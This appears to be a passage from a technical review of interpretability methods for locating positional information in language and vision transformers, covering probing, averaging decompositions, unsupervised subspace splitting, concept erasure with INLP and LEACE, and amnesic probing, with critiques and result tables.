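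Limisiewicz and Mareček applied the probe to all 24 layers of BERT-large, using English sentences. Besides dependency trees, they tested word meaning, position and, as a control, random trees. For word meaning, they used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns and verbs from general to specific. For position, "depth" is a word's index in its sentence, and "distance" is the difference between two words' indices.

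The table gives the results for position at the best layer, with the tasks trained separately. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions are in the right order.

| Sparsity penalty λ | Index: dimensions | Index: correlation | Distance: dimensions | Distance: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.983 | 98 | 0.979 |
| 0.005 | 11 | 0.982 | 38 | 0.978 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 0.981 | 14 | 0.975 |
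| 0.1 | 3 | 0.981 | 11 | 0.970 |

Without the sparsity penalty, the probe for the index needs only 20 of the 1,024 rotated dimensions. Cutting these to three makes little difference, but it matters which ones are removed. Dropping a random half of the 20 lowered the correlation to 0.526. Dropping a random half of the 263 dimensions used for distances in WordNet lowered the correlation only from 0.805 to 0.722. Limisiewicz and Mareček conclude that position is concentrated in a few dimensions and word meaning is more spread out.

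The dimension counts for distance partly reflect the mathematics of the probe. Take three consecutive words, with a step a from the first to the second and a step b from the second to the third. Both squared lengths should be 1, and the squared distance from first to third should be 2. But

‖a + b‖² = 1 + 1 + 2a·b

which equals 2 only if the steps are perpendicular. By the same argument, a perfect fit for a sentence of n words requires n − 1 perpendicular steps, and so n − 1 dimensions. The index needs only one, along which word t lies at √t. The larger count for distance is therefore not evidence that BERT stores relative position more diffusely than the index.

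The rotation made a large difference. A probe that could only scale BERT's original coordinates reached a correlation of 0.232 for the index. This doesn't rule out that a few original coordinates hold position, because the scaling-only probe adds up squares and, unlike an ordinary linear probe, cannot subtract one coordinate from another.

It is also unclear which kind of position the probe detected. If BERT received one sentence at a time, a word's index in its sentence matched its index in the input, apart from shifts caused by the start marker and by words split into several tokens. The probe may therefore largely have recovered the position vectors that BERT adds at its input. This would fit the scores, which were highest in the lower layers and fell sharply towards the last, much as they did in Lequeu and colleagues' encoder with added position vectors. The result provides little evidence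 about within-segment position in a longer text.

### Position shares dimensions with syntax

Limisiewicz and Mareček also trained probes for all eight tasks together and counted the dimensions the tasks shared. The table shows their counts for layer 16, where the syntax probes did best. The numbers in brackets are the overlaps expected if each task's dimensions were chosen at random from all 1,024.

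| Task | Dimensions used | Shared with index (14 used) | Shared with positional distance (70 used) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax, depth | 62 | 10 (0.8) | 19 (4.2) |
| Syntax, distance | 126 | 9 (1.7) | 23 (8.6) |
| Word meaning, depth | 20 | 0 (0.3) | 4 (1.4) |
| Word meaning, distance | 131 | 0 (1.8) | 7 (9.0) |
| Random trees, depth | 131 | 13 (1.8) | 33 (9.0) |
| Random trees, distance | 262 | 10 (3.6) | 50 (17.9) |

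Position shares far more dimensions with syntax than expected by chance. It shares few with word meaning, roughly the number expected by chance. Syntax and word meaning are more clearly separate, since they share no dimensions at this layer, while about 16 would be expected by chance for the two distance tasks alone. These comparisons are crude because they assume that all 1,024 dimensions are equally likely to be chosen.

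Two tasks can share dimensions without any real connection between the properties. The random trees have nothing to do with the sentences, yet their depth task uses 13 of the 14 dimensions that the index task uses. This may be because a probe for random trees still has to place the words of a sentence at plausible average distances from one another, and the positional dimensions reliably keep the words apart. The counts also ignore the size of the weights, so a dimension that barely affects a prediction counts as much as one that dominates it.

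### When sentence structure follows word order

An even simpler possible explanation for the overlap with syntax is that the syntax probe uses position as a substitute for structure. In "The river rose fast", the dependency tree is a chain from "the" to "river" to "rose" to "fast". The number of links between any two words equals the difference between their indices, so a probe that used only position would get every distance right. Limisiewicz and Mareček suggest something similar for the shared dimensions, since words' relative positions often indicate which words are linked. Counting the shared dimensions can't show whether they contain only position or structure that correlates with it.

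Later work confirms that structural probes rely partly on how close words are in a sentence. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained these probes on layer 16 of BERT-large, the layer in the table above, and of two newer models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The probes were more likely to link words that were closer together. In simple sentences with adverbs between subject and verb, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words lowered the accuracy for the subject–verb link by 0.4. Across ordinary text, however, the probes still found syntactic links far more accurately than a baseline that used only linear distance.

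Comparing links of the same length makes it easier to separate structure from position. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, did this for about 40 grammatical relations in five models, including BERT-base and GPT-J-6B. Average accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. For some relations, including negation and auxiliary verbs, the decline closely followed

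accuracy = a + b ln(distance)

while coordinating conjunctions and clauses that serve as objects deviated from it considerably. Relations with similar grammatical roles tended to have similar curves. The variety of the words that a relation's dependents attach to also affected accuracy, largely independently of distance. Two relations can therefore have different accuracies at the same distance, which distance alone cannot explain.

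These studies measure whole probes, so they don't show what the shared dimensions in BERT-large contain. Conditional probing could help. A baseline probe would predict two words' distance in the tree from their positions alone, and a second probe would use both the positions and the shared dimensions. The baseline should be able to fit nonlinear functions of position, since otherwise the second probe might do better just because the shared dimensions encode such a function. If adding the shared dimensions didn't improve the prediction, the syntax probe had probably been using them for position. Deleting them and probing again would instead test whether the rest of the vector can replace them.

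### Does a good score mean a good ranking?

A search for dimensions usually produces a ranking, which researchers often judge by training a probe on the top k coordinates. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. A strong probe on badly chosen coordinates can score higher than a weak probe on good ones.

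Antverg and Belinkov tested this by pairing rankings and probes from different methods. One ranking came from the Gaussian search and another from the size of a linear probe's weights. The third, *Probeless*, uses no probe and ranks each coordinate by how much its average differs between a property's values, such as singular and plural. They also reversed each ranking and added a random one. They tested all seven rankings with both a Gaussian and a linear probe, in 156 combinations of language, property and layer of multilingual BERT.

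In almost half of the combinations, the rankings performed as expected: the proper ones did best, then the random one, then the reversed ones. In the others, one probe could do better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. The Gaussian probe was usually more accurate than the linear probe but less selective on Hewitt and Liang's control task, which suggests that it memorised words. Its ranking was still useful for small sets of dimensions, where the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own.

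The random subsets that Stańczak and colleagues used partly address this objection. No method chose those coordinates, so the scores compare only the probes and don't show which method produces the best ranking.

Antverg and Belinkov also object that a coordinate can contain information the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses the top-ranked coordinates, they shifted those coordinates of a word from the average for one value towards the average for another, for example from singular to plural. They then counted how often the model predicted the same word in a different form. For number in Spanish at layer 12, this happened in 40% of predictions when they changed 80 coordinates using the Probeless ranking, compared with 23% for 150 coordinates using the linear ranking and 16% for 140 using the Gaussian ranking. For English tense, the linear ranking did slightly better than Probeless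 but needed about twice as many coordinates.

However, this test favours Probeless, because each shift is proportional to the difference between the averages and Probeless selects the coordinates where that difference is greatest. It therefore tends to move the hidden state further than another ranking does with the same number of coordinates. Rescaling the shifts to the same total length would show how much of its advantage comes from choosing coordinates that the model uses.

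Fan and colleagues agreed that probe accuracy is a poor way to judge rankings. On parts of speech in BERT, a linear probe was 92% accurate with either 100 random coordinates or the 30 best from Probeless. They proposed judging each method by how much it agrees with the others, on the assumption that coordinates found by several methods are more informative. Of the six methods they compared, Probeless agreed most with the rest and the Gaussian search least. On average, Probeless shared about 42% of its top coordinates with another method, compared with 16% for the Gaussian search and 4% for a random choice.

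Agreement among the methods is weak evidence of correctness, because three of the six rank coordinates by the weights of a linear probe and differ only in the penalty. The Gaussian search may also disagree for a good reason. Suppose two coordinates are identical and a third is different but less informative. Probeless finds coordinates that vary with the property, so it puts the two identical ones first. The Gaussian search is greedy and finds a small set that predicts the property. After it takes one of the identical coordinates, the other adds nothing, so it takes the third coordinate next.

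The three dimensions found in BERT-large may not be the only ones that hold position, because the probe that found them was trained with a sparsity penalty, which favors leaving out duplicates. A search for where position is stored should therefore also check for copies.

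## Separating position from content by averaging and unsupervised decomposition

A trained probe can find only the property it was trained to predict. Other methods divide the hidden states first and identify the parts afterwards. One averages the hidden states at each index over many texts and treats whatever stays constant as positional. Another rotates the vector space to split it into parts that depend on each other as little as possible. Both have found compact positional parts in GPT-2. However, averaging cannot identify positional information that varies between texts at the same index, such as a token's place in its sentence.

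### Splitting hidden states into averages

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split every hidden state in a layer into four parts. For token t of text c,

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

Here μ is the mean of all the layer's hidden states. The positional part pos(t) is the mean at index t across all texts, minus μ. The context part ctx(c) is the mean across all tokens of text c, minus μ. The residual is the remainder, which contains everything that depends on both the text and the index, including the particular word at that place. Statisticians use the same split in two-way analysis of variance to separate the effects of two factors in an experiment.

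A small example shows what the positional part misses. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state counts the tokens since the start of the sentence. Text A is a single sentence of four tokens, and text B is two sentences of two tokens each:

| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Text B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean at this index | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| pos(t) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

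The overall mean is 1, and the squared distances of the eight values from it add up to 8. The positional part accounts for 2 × (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) = 4 of this. The means of the two texts are 1.5 and 0.5, so the context part is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B and accounts for 4 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. The residual is 0.5 or −0.5 at every token and accounts for the remaining 2. The positional part therefore accounts for only half of the total, even though the coordinate records nothing except place in the sentence.

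Even half is high, because both texts start with a new sentence. If a researcher cuts texts at arbitrary points, the sentence boundaries fall at different indices in each, and the average place in the sentence is about the same at every index. With C unrelated texts, the positional part keeps only about 1/C of the variance, by chance, which is 0.016% for 6,400 texts. Probes recovered within-segment position from the semantic block of Lequeu and colleagues' encoder, but averaging would exclude it from the positional part whichever block held it.

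### Positional averages in four language models

Song and Zhong applied the method to GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, using 6,400 samples. They left out the first token, which attracts so much attention that it distorts the results, and the last layer, which usually has little positional content. The table gives averages across layers, with ranges across text collections.

| Model | How position enters | Rank of positional part | Relative size | Cosine of position and context |
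|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Added vectors | 11.4–11.7 | 0.76–0.84 | 0.04–0.05 |
| BERT | Added vectors | 12.5–12.6 | 0.76–0.78 | 0.04–0.05 |
| BLOOM | Bias on attention scores | 10.0–10.2 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.15–0.16 |
| Llama 2 | Rotary encoding | 8.7–9.4 | 0.07–0.21 | 0.19–0.32 |

The rank estimates how many directions of the positional part stand out from noise. It is low in every model compared with the hidden states' 768 to 4,096 coordinates. The relative size compares the strongest direction of the positional part with the strongest direction of all the hidden states after subtracting μ, so it isn't a share of variance.

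The rank also doesn't measure how evenly the directions share the variation. A second measure, the *stable rank*, divides the total squared size of the positional part by its squared size along its strongest direction. The stable rank is about 2 in most layers of GPT-2 and close to 1 in most of the layers reported for Llama 2. Llama 2's positional part therefore lies mostly along one direction, with small contributions from several others.

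Llama 2 adds no positional information to its embeddings, so its embedding layer gives a rough noise level. The relative size there is 0.03 to 0.04, which can come only from chance in sampling and from words that tend to appear at certain positions. In most later layers, it is 0.06 to 0.07 on Wikipedia text, not far above the noise level, and about 0.15 on general web text.

Words that tend to appear at certain positions could produce a positional part in any model. To test whether the structure persists with unusual input, Song and Zhong also fed BLOOM random tokens, which are equally likely at every position. The positional part kept a similar shape and had an estimated rank of 10.4, so the network must produce this structure itself.

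### Are position and context orthogonal?

Song and Zhong conclude that the positional and context parts are nearly orthogonal. They scale each pos(t) and ctx(c) to length 1 and take the dot products, which gives the cosines in the table. A cosine of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of about 87 degrees.

Because of the averaging, the vectors pos(t) sum to zero over all indices and the vectors ctx(c) sum to zero over all texts, so the dot products of all the unscaled pairs also sum to zero. Individual pairs can still point in similar or opposite directions, so small cosines between them are a finding about the network rather than a result of the averaging.

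The finding holds better for some models than for others. Song and Zhong give about 0.1 as the value for random vectors. GPT-2 and BERT are below it, but BLOOM and Llama 2 are above it, and Llama 2's highest value, 0.32, corresponds to an angle of only 72 degrees. The values for BLOOM and Llama 2 also vary a lot between layers, with standard deviations of 0.20 to 0.27, so a few layers may account for the high values.

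The chance level is uncertain because the paper describes the measure in one place as an average and in another as a maximum over all pairs. If the scores are averages of absolute cosines, random vectors with d coordinates should score about √(2/(πd)). That is 0.03 for GPT-2 and 0.01 for Llama 2, so GPT-2 would be slightly above chance and Llama 2 far above it. If the scores are maxima over many pairs, the chance level would be higher. Publishing the distribution of the cosines for each layer would settle this.

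Even perfect orthogonality would separate position only from what a whole text has in common, mainly its topic. In GPT-2, the context parts of passages from the same web document had an average cosine of 0.44, versus 0.10 for different documents. The meaning of an individual word is mostly in the residual, which Song and Zhong call non-negligible but did not study closely.

The attention analysis combines the context part and the residual into one non-positional part. A query–key score then splits into four terms, one for each way of pairing a part of the query token's hidden state with a part of the key token's. In an example GPT-2 head that attends to neighbouring tokens, the term that uses only positional parts dominates. The term that uses only non-positional parts dominates in heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token or to the token after that copy. The non-positional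 parts could still carry information about a token's place in the sentence, so the size of this term does not show that a head relies on meaning alone.

### The shape of learned position vectors

In GPT-2 and BERT, position starts out in few dimensions. In *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure*, Wennberg and Henter (2024) applied *principal component analysis* to the position vectors that 12 versions of BERT and its more compact relative ALBERT add to their word embeddings. This method finds perpendicular directions in order of how much variance they capture.

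In one version of BERT-base, eight directions capture half the variance of the position vectors, compared with 185 for the word embeddings. Across the 12 models, capturing half the variance takes 1.4% to 5.5% of the available components for position and 19% to 30% for words. However, BERT also has many weaker positional directions, since ten directions capture only 62% of the positional variance in this version of BERT-base, compared with almost all of it in some ALBERT models.

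The main directions come in pairs that behave like the sine and cosine of one angle. As the position index increases, the position vector moves round a circle in the plane of each pair, at a different speed for each. In one ALBERT model, the dominant pairs make 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns over 512 positions. The fastest pair distinguishes neighbouring positions, which are about 34 degrees apart on its circle. On the slowest pair's circle they are less than one degree apart, so that pair distinguishes regions of the text instead.

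GPT-2's position vectors have a similar structure. In *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Adam Yedidia found that three dimensions explain 90% of their variance in the smallest version. Plotted in those dimensions, the vectors for successive positions form a helix. The pattern was clear in eight of the nine GPT-2 models he examined, but not in GPT-2 XL, the largest of OpenAI's versions, and he had no explanation for the exception.

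A comment on Yedidia's post suggests that a helix makes it easy to look back a fixed number of tokens. Suppose the circular part of the position vector is (cos ωt, sin ωt). An attention head can rotate the query of token t back by the angle ωN and compare it with the key of token s:

score(t, s) = cos(ω(t − N − s))

This score peaks at s = t − N, N tokens back, and the same rotation works for every t. If the network had placed the positions along a straight line, the score would rise or fall steadily with s instead of peaking N tokens back. Positions on a circle alone would repeat after a full turn, but the third dimension of the helix distinguishes one turn from the next.

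Yedidia also plotted GPT-2's word embeddings in the same three dimensions and found that most of their magnitude lies in other dimensions. Adding a word embedding to a position embedding is therefore almost like concatenating them. GPT-2's designers reserved no coordinates for position, so training seems to have created a rough positional subspace, at least at the input.

These two studies cover only the input vectors. Song and Zhong found that their position averages trace similar smooth curves in later layers. They argue that the network does not simply copy this geometry forward, since GPT-2's hidden states in later layers have almost no similarity to those at layer 0. That comparison uses whole hidden states, so it is weak evidence about the positional part alone. The smoothness depends on the training data. In a small transformer trained only on addition problems, the ten lowest frequencies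 explained about half of the similarity pattern among the position averages, compared with more than 99% in GPT-2.

### Patch location in vision transformers

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) adapts the averaging method to images. It subtracts the overall mean and the mean at each patch location. The remainder, called the *content factor*, includes both the context part and the residual of the earlier formula.

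The study ran 5,000 ImageNet photographs through a vision transformer trained with class labels, which divides each image into 196 patches, and DINOv2, which was trained without labels and uses 256 patches. It then trained linear probes to identify a patch's exact location from its hidden state. For DINOv2, the task had 256 classes and 1.28 million training examples.

Before factoring, the probes were almost perfect in the early layers. Location stayed decodable for longer in DINOv2, especially in layers 5 to 8, but accuracy fell to about 20% in the deepest layers of both networks. That is still about 50 times the 0.4% chance level for 256 locations. When the probes received only the content factor, accuracy was at chance in every layer. The study presents this as confirmation that the factoring separates position from content without leakage.

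The chance result follows almost entirely from the construction. After the subtraction, the hidden states at every location have a mean of zero. A logistic probe with all its weights at zero gives each of the 256 locations a probability of 1/256. To see whether other weights would do better, take the gradient of its loss for location k:

(1/256) Σ (all hidden states) − Σ (hidden states at location k) = 0 − 0

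The loss of a logistic probe is convex, so a point with zero gradient is a global minimum, and no linear probe can achieve a lower training loss than one that ignores its input. The study scored the probes on the same tokens it used to train them, and it appears to have calculated the means from the same 5,000 images. Accuracy near chance was therefore guaranteed, whatever the networks had learned. New images would test whether the location means generalise, but they wouldn't show that the content factor contains no positional information.

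A nonlinear probe could find positional information that a linear probe misses. Suppose a coordinate is 1 or −1 with equal probability at the centre of an image, and 3 or −3 with equal probability at the edge. Its mean is zero in both places, so subtracting the means leaves it unchanged, and a linear probe learns nothing about position from it. The square of the coordinate is 1 at the centre and 9 at the edge, so squaring separates the two places perfectly. A similar pattern seems plausible in photographs, where the centre usually contains objects and the corners often contain background. The study reports no nonlinear probe on the content factor.

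The accuracies before factoring are real findings, because nothing in the construction determines them. Scoring on held-out images would make them more reliable. The positional averages for the patches keep the layout of a two-dimensional grid throughout DINOv2, but collapse towards a line by layer 5 in the supervised network.

The study then splits the matrix that compares queries and keys into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key, and measures how strongly each factor drives each pair. Interactions involving content account for most of the attention in both networks, and DINOv2 relies more on interactions between content and position. The authors take this as evidence that attention mainly exchanges meaning. But a patch's place within an object, such as the left edge of a dog, changes from image to image, so averaging assigns it to content, and the measured share of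 content includes this kind of position.

### Dividing the space without labels

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, do not average at all. Their method learns a rotation R of the hidden states, divides the rotated coordinates into groups, and treats each group as a subspace. With z = Rh, it chooses the rotation that minimises

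(1/N) Σ_s Σ_n ‖z_s(n) − z_s(n*)‖

where z_s(n) is the component of hidden state n in subspace s, and n* is its nearest neighbour within that subspace.

Close neighbours in a subspace are a sign that it holds few properties at once. Suppose a researcher samples 1,000 hidden states from equally likely combinations of 10 positions and 100 words. A subspace that holds only position has 10 possible values, so nearly every hidden state has about 100 exact matches. A subspace that holds both properties has 1,000 possible values, and more than a third of the hidden states have no exact match.

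There is also a justification from information theory. Distances to nearest neighbours can estimate *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a variable is. The dependence among the subspaces is

Σ_s H(z_s) − H(z)

A rotation leaves the entropy of the whole vector, H(z), unchanged, so reducing the entropies of the subspaces makes them less dependent on one another. Huang and Hahn's method minimises these entropies only approximately, because it minimises the distances themselves, while the entropy estimate uses their logarithms.

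For GPT-2 Small, the method starts with 32-dimensional subspaces. During training, it merges any two whose mutual information stays above a threshold relative to their size. At the output of the fifth layer, this produced 11 subspaces of 32 to 128 dimensions each.

Huang and Hahn tested the result on two tasks, after earlier researchers had traced how GPT-2 Small performs them. One is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The other is to give a year later than a starting year. In five tests, they replaced the value in one subspace at a time with the value from a changed input and measured the effect on the output. The tests targeted the previous word, the order of the two names (at two layers), the repeated name and the starting year. If a subspace holds the relevant information, replacing its value should have a large effect, and replacing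 the values in the others should have little.

They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace accounts for all of it. They also calculated it after dividing each effect by the subspace's size or variance, so that a subspace's effect would not look large just because the subspace was large. The overall average was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative, which clustered learned features, and 0.21 for a random rotation. In the test for the previous word, one subspace had an effect of 3.60 and the next largest had 0.03.

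The average of 0.71 is somewhat optimistic, because Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 training settings using the same five tests. But the 24 settings averaged 0.63, and 22 of them beat the best alternative, so the advantage does not depend on that choice.

One of the 32-dimensional subspaces in the fifth layer appears to hold absolute position. Huang and Hahn took a token at about index 118 and searched more than a million hidden states for ones pointing in a similar direction within this subspace. The matches were different words in different texts, but all were near index 118. Searches from tokens at indices 384 and 565 also found matches near those indices. Other subspaces seemed to hold the current word, the previous word, repetition or the topic, and two had no clear interpretation.

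These examples are good evidence that the subspace holds position, but they don't show how precisely, or whether it is the only one that does. Ridge probes on the 32 dimensions, on the other 736 and on the whole vector would answer both questions. None of the five replacement tests targeted a token's index, so they don't show whether GPT-2 uses this subspace for the index. The subspace may also be too large. Song and Zhong estimate that the positional part has 11 dimensions at this depth, but Huang and Hahn's method cannot produce a subspace smaller than the 32-dimensional units it starts with. The other 21 dimensions could hold something else.

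The method could in principle find a word's place in its sentence, since it does not require a property to have the same value at the same index in every text. However, that place depends heavily on punctuation and other words, so the method might merge it with them. Huang and Hahn did not identify a subspace for this property.

### Word index and token index

The order of the two names in Huang and Hahn's tests is also a kind of position. Earlier work on that task found that attention heads pass on whether a name comes first or second, and that this signal still works when researchers transfer it between sentences where the names are at different token indices. This finding led Nanda to ask, in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, whether models also count units larger than tokens, such as words.

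He gave GPT-2 Small a fixed opening of about 19 tokens followed by seven random words, each one to three tokens long, so the fifth word could end at many token indices. He trained a logistic probe on layer 3 to predict a word's place in the list from the hidden state at its last token. The training and validation prompts used different words, so the probe could not succeed by memorising them.

Nanda did not record the probe's overall accuracy, but it would not have been very informative, because longer lists take up more tokens. The last token of word k, counting from 0, is on average 2(k + 1) tokens into the list. Given how he sampled the words, a linear fit on the token index alone would predict the word's number with an R² of 0.86. Comparing words that end at the same token index is more useful. Among these words, the probe's guesses still clearly tended towards the correct number, especially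 for the first few words, but they were much less reliable for later ones.

This suggests that the hidden state contains more than the token index, but the probe may have used a simpler cue. A token that begins with a space and ends a word must be a one-token word. A word that ends at the sixth token of the list can be the second word only if both words have three tokens, so a one-token word there must be at least the third. A probe that combined the token index with the initial space could therefore beat the index alone, even if the model did not count words. Nanda mentions this cue and notes that he did not balance the token indices or test whether the model uses the directions the probe found.

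The experiment also shows how much an averaging method depends on the sample of texts. All of Nanda's lists start at the same index, so averaging the word numbers at each token index would assign at least 86% of their variance to the positional part. In passages cut at arbitrary points, almost all of the variance in word number would go to the context part and the residual. Conditional probing would avoid this problem by using the token index and whether the token begins with a space as its baseline.

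## Removing a subspace and testing what remains

Researchers look for further copies of position in a hidden state by deleting the directions they have already found and training a new probe on what is left. To test whether the network uses the deleted information, they can also feed the altered vectors to the rest of the network and check whether its output gets worse. The result depends heavily on which directions are deleted. In BERT, deleting grammatical labels with a 2020 method almost destroyed the model's word predictions, but a 2025 repeat with more precise methods found far smaller effects.

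### Which direction to delete

If the matrix P projects vectors onto the unwanted subspace, projecting that subspace out of a hidden state x leaves

x′ = (I − P)x

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The test needs a new probe, trained on x′, because the old one uses only directions that are now gone.

An obvious choice is to delete the old probe's weight vector, but this can leave part of the property behind. Take the earlier suppressor example as a vector with two coordinates, x = (y + n, n), with variances of 1 for y and 9 for n. The perfect probe has the weights (1, −1). Deleting that direction leaves only the component along (1, 1), which is proportional to

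(y + n) + n = y + 2n

This has variance 1 + 36 = 37 and covariance 1 with y, so a new probe reaches an R² of 1/37, or about 0.027.

We now delete a different direction, the one given by each coordinate's covariance with y. The first coordinate has covariance 1 and the second has 0, so the direction is (1, 0). Deleting it leaves (0, n), and the R² of any linear probe is 0.

The covariance direction works in general. Let c be the vector of covariances between the coordinates of x and the property y, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of x. With the best constant b, a linear probe with weights w has a mean squared error of

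Var(y) − 2w·c + wᵀΣw

The last term cannot be negative, so if c = 0, no weights can beat w = 0, which amounts to guessing the mean. If c is not zero, moving w slightly from 0 towards c lowers the error. A linear probe can therefore beat guessing the mean exactly when some coordinate of x covaries with y. Projecting out c removes all of this covariance, since (I − P)c = 0. The best probe's weights are Σ⁻¹c, which can point in quite a different direction from c when the coordinates are correlated.

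For categories such as parts of speech, the matching condition is that the vectors of every category have the same mean. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that no linear predictor can then beat a constant prediction under any convex loss, including the usual training objectives for probes. But accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose one coordinate is always 0 in category B, while in category A it is −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. Both means are 0, but if the categories are equally common, a classifier that assigns everything below −0.5 to A and the rest to B is right five times out of six. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC. A linear probe can therefore score slightly above chance even when the erasure is complete in this sense.

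### From repeated deletion to LEACE

*Iterative nullspace projection*, or INLP, repeats the deletion to remove information about the property that remains after the first round. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier, delete the directions it uses, train another on the result, and continue until a new classifier does no better than guessing. In the two-coordinate example, a similar procedure with linear probes would delete (1, −1) in the first round and (1, 1) in the second. That would remove y, but also n and everything else in the vector.

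*Mean projection* takes its directions from the category averages instead. With two categories, one of which makes up a share q of the examples, the covariance vector is

c = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two means. Deleting the line between the means therefore deletes the covariance direction in a single step. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, compared this with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors. One projection blocked linear classifiers about as well and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

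LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, also brings the covariance to zero, but makes the smallest possible mean squared change to the vectors. It first rescales them so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then projects out the covariance directions and reverses the rescaling. For a single numerical property, its formula reduces to

x′ = x − c (ŷ − ȳ) / Var(ŷ)

where ŷ is the best linear probe's prediction and ȳ is the mean of y. LEACE thus subtracts from each coordinate only what the probe's prediction explains. In the example, the prediction equals y, so the result is

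(y + n − y, n) = (n, n)

LEACE has removed y and kept n in both coordinates. The mean squared change is 1, compared with 10 for deleting the first coordinate, although a linear probe scores 0 after either edit.

Erasing a number or a two-way category requires removing at most one direction, and erasing a property with K categories requires removing at most K − 1. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT by removing 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance. In Lequeu and colleagues' encoder, erasing within-segment position from the semantic block would require removing only one direction, and it would be better to find that direction from covariance than from the probe's weights.

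### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network uses a property by deleting it. They deleted grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT-base with INLP, passed the altered hidden states to the word-prediction step, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word.

Any deletion can do some harm, so one control deleted the same number of random directions. A second control restored the correct labels to the model and retrained its prediction step. If accuracy recovered, the loss of the labels could account for the damage. The table shows the results when the model could see the word it had to predict. Its accuracy in that setting was about 94% before any deletion.

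| Deleted property | Probe accuracy before | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

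Elazar and colleagues concluded that word prediction depends on the first four properties but not on phrase boundaries, even though a probe could detect them well. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much deletion harmed word prediction.

The damage increases with the number of deleted directions, and the two columns rank all six properties in the same order. The same is true when BERT predicts hidden words. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that these unequal deletions prevent a comparison of the properties' importance. The random control partly corrects for this, but when INLP deletes nearly every direction, little remains to compare. For dependency labels with hidden words, the real and random deletions both reduced accuracy to 4.67%.

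The evidence for coarse part of speech is stronger. When the words were hidden, deleting part-of-speech information lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, while random deletion lowered it only to 73%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. The altered model also tended to replace words such as "and" with words such as "rotate". General damage to the model would not obviously produce this pattern.

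Elazar and colleagues point out that a word's position in its sentence is correlated with its syntactic function, so deleting either may remove part of the other. A newer method, SPLINCE, addresses this problem by erasing one property while preserving the vectors' covariance with a second, chosen property. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes SPLINCE as adding this covariance constraint to LEACE's. An experimenter could use it to erase position while protecting syntactic function, at least as measured by linear probes.

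### The 2025 repeat

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for three of the properties. INLP deleted between 240 and 779 directions per property, while mean projection and LEACE deleted between 12 and 45. These are the word accuracies, again with the target word visible and 94.12% before deletion:

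| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74% | 14.60% | 72.95% |
| Random control for INLP | 4.67% | 4.86% | 90.21% |
| Mean projection | 79.49% | 65.39% | 86.87% |
| Random control for mean projection | 93.98% | 93.85% | 94.05% |
| LEACE | 86.82% | 70.96% | 90.18% |
| Random control for LEACE | 93.71% | 94.01% | 93.95% |

For two of the three properties, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the directions INLP found. The 2020 finding for fine part of speech therefore did not replicate. INLP needed more rounds this time and deleted 765 directions instead of 585, so the random control dropped from 56% to 5%.

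With mean projection and LEACE, removing any of the three properties reduced accuracy more than removing random directions. Deleting dependency labels with LEACE lowered accuracy by only 7 points, compared with 87 in the original study, and fine part of speech became the most important property. Supplying the correct labels after deletion also restored accuracy more fully than it had with INLP. For dependency labels, accuracy returned to about 97% after either of the newer methods, compared with 87% after INLP.

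Probes reached nearly the same accuracy after LEACE as after mean projection, but removing dependency labels reduced the model's performance by 14.6 points with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE. The extra loss presumably comes from other information that mean projection removed. Comparing two nearly complete erasures can therefore give a rough idea of how much loss comes from removing other information, and the loss from one method should not be treated as an exact measure of how much the model relies on a property.

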